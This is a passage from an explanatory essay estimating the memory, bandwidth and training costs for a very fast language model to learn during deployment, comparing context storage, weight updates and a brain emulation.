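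Unlike a person, who learns all day, a deployed language model normally has fixed weights. What it learns during a task stays in its context, the text it is currently processing. For every token in the context, the program stores lists of numbers called keys and values as part of the model's running state, and it usually reads all of them to produce the next token.

Erdil gives the size of this store for two models. Mistral Large 2 needs about 360 kilobytes per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes 36 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the stored numbers and needs about 60 kilobytes per token, so the same context takes 6 gigabytes. At 4 million tokens a second, reading 36 gigabytes for every token would take 144 petabytes per second, more than the 80 petabytes per second needed for the weights in the illustration.

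Long contexts also delay the start of a reply. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the wait before the first token. For two versions of GPT-5.6, each extra stretch of context added more delay than the one before. For two Claude models, the delay grew nearly in proportion to context length.

A model writing 4 million tokens a second would fill a context of 100,000 tokens, about seven hours of speech, in 25 milliseconds. If it instead kept everything, it would have to hold 5.9 billion tokens to cover 70 years of a person's life, at 4 tokens a second for 16 hours a day. The table shows what it would take to store all these tokens and read them for every new one.

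| | Storage for 70 years | Memory traffic at 4 million tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 360 kilobytes per token | 2.1 petabytes | 8.5 × 10²¹ bytes per second |
| 60 kilobytes per token | 0.35 petabytes | 1.4 × 10²¹ bytes per second |

By coincidence, the first row is the same size as the stored description of a brain, and its memory traffic is close to the emulation's. A sensible designer wouldn't build the model this way, because most of a lifetime's text is irrelevant to predicting the next word. The model could use far less bandwidth by keeping summaries or by searching stored text for the relevant parts.

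The alternative is to change the weights. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing it, so doing both takes about four times as much as producing it alone. A common training method also keeps about 16 bytes per weight. For the 40 billion active weights in the illustration, that is 640 gigabytes instead of 20. Updating the weights after every token would mean reading and writing all 640 gigabytes 4 million times a second, or about 5 exabytes per second. Updating them every 1,000 tokens, or about every four minutes at a speaking rate, would take only 5 petabytes per second.

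So learning could multiply the model's memory by about 30 and still leave it thousands of times smaller than the emulation. Forgetting is a harder problem, because networks trained on new material tend to lose some of what they learned before. Engineers can reduce this loss by mixing in old material, but this requires more training. It is also unclear whether frequent small updates would let a model build up skills over years as a person does.

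Weights built into a chip can't change. At a million times human speed, the two months it takes to make a new chip would last about 167,000 subjective years. Until the new chip arrived, everything the model learned would have to fit in its adapters, its context or external storage.
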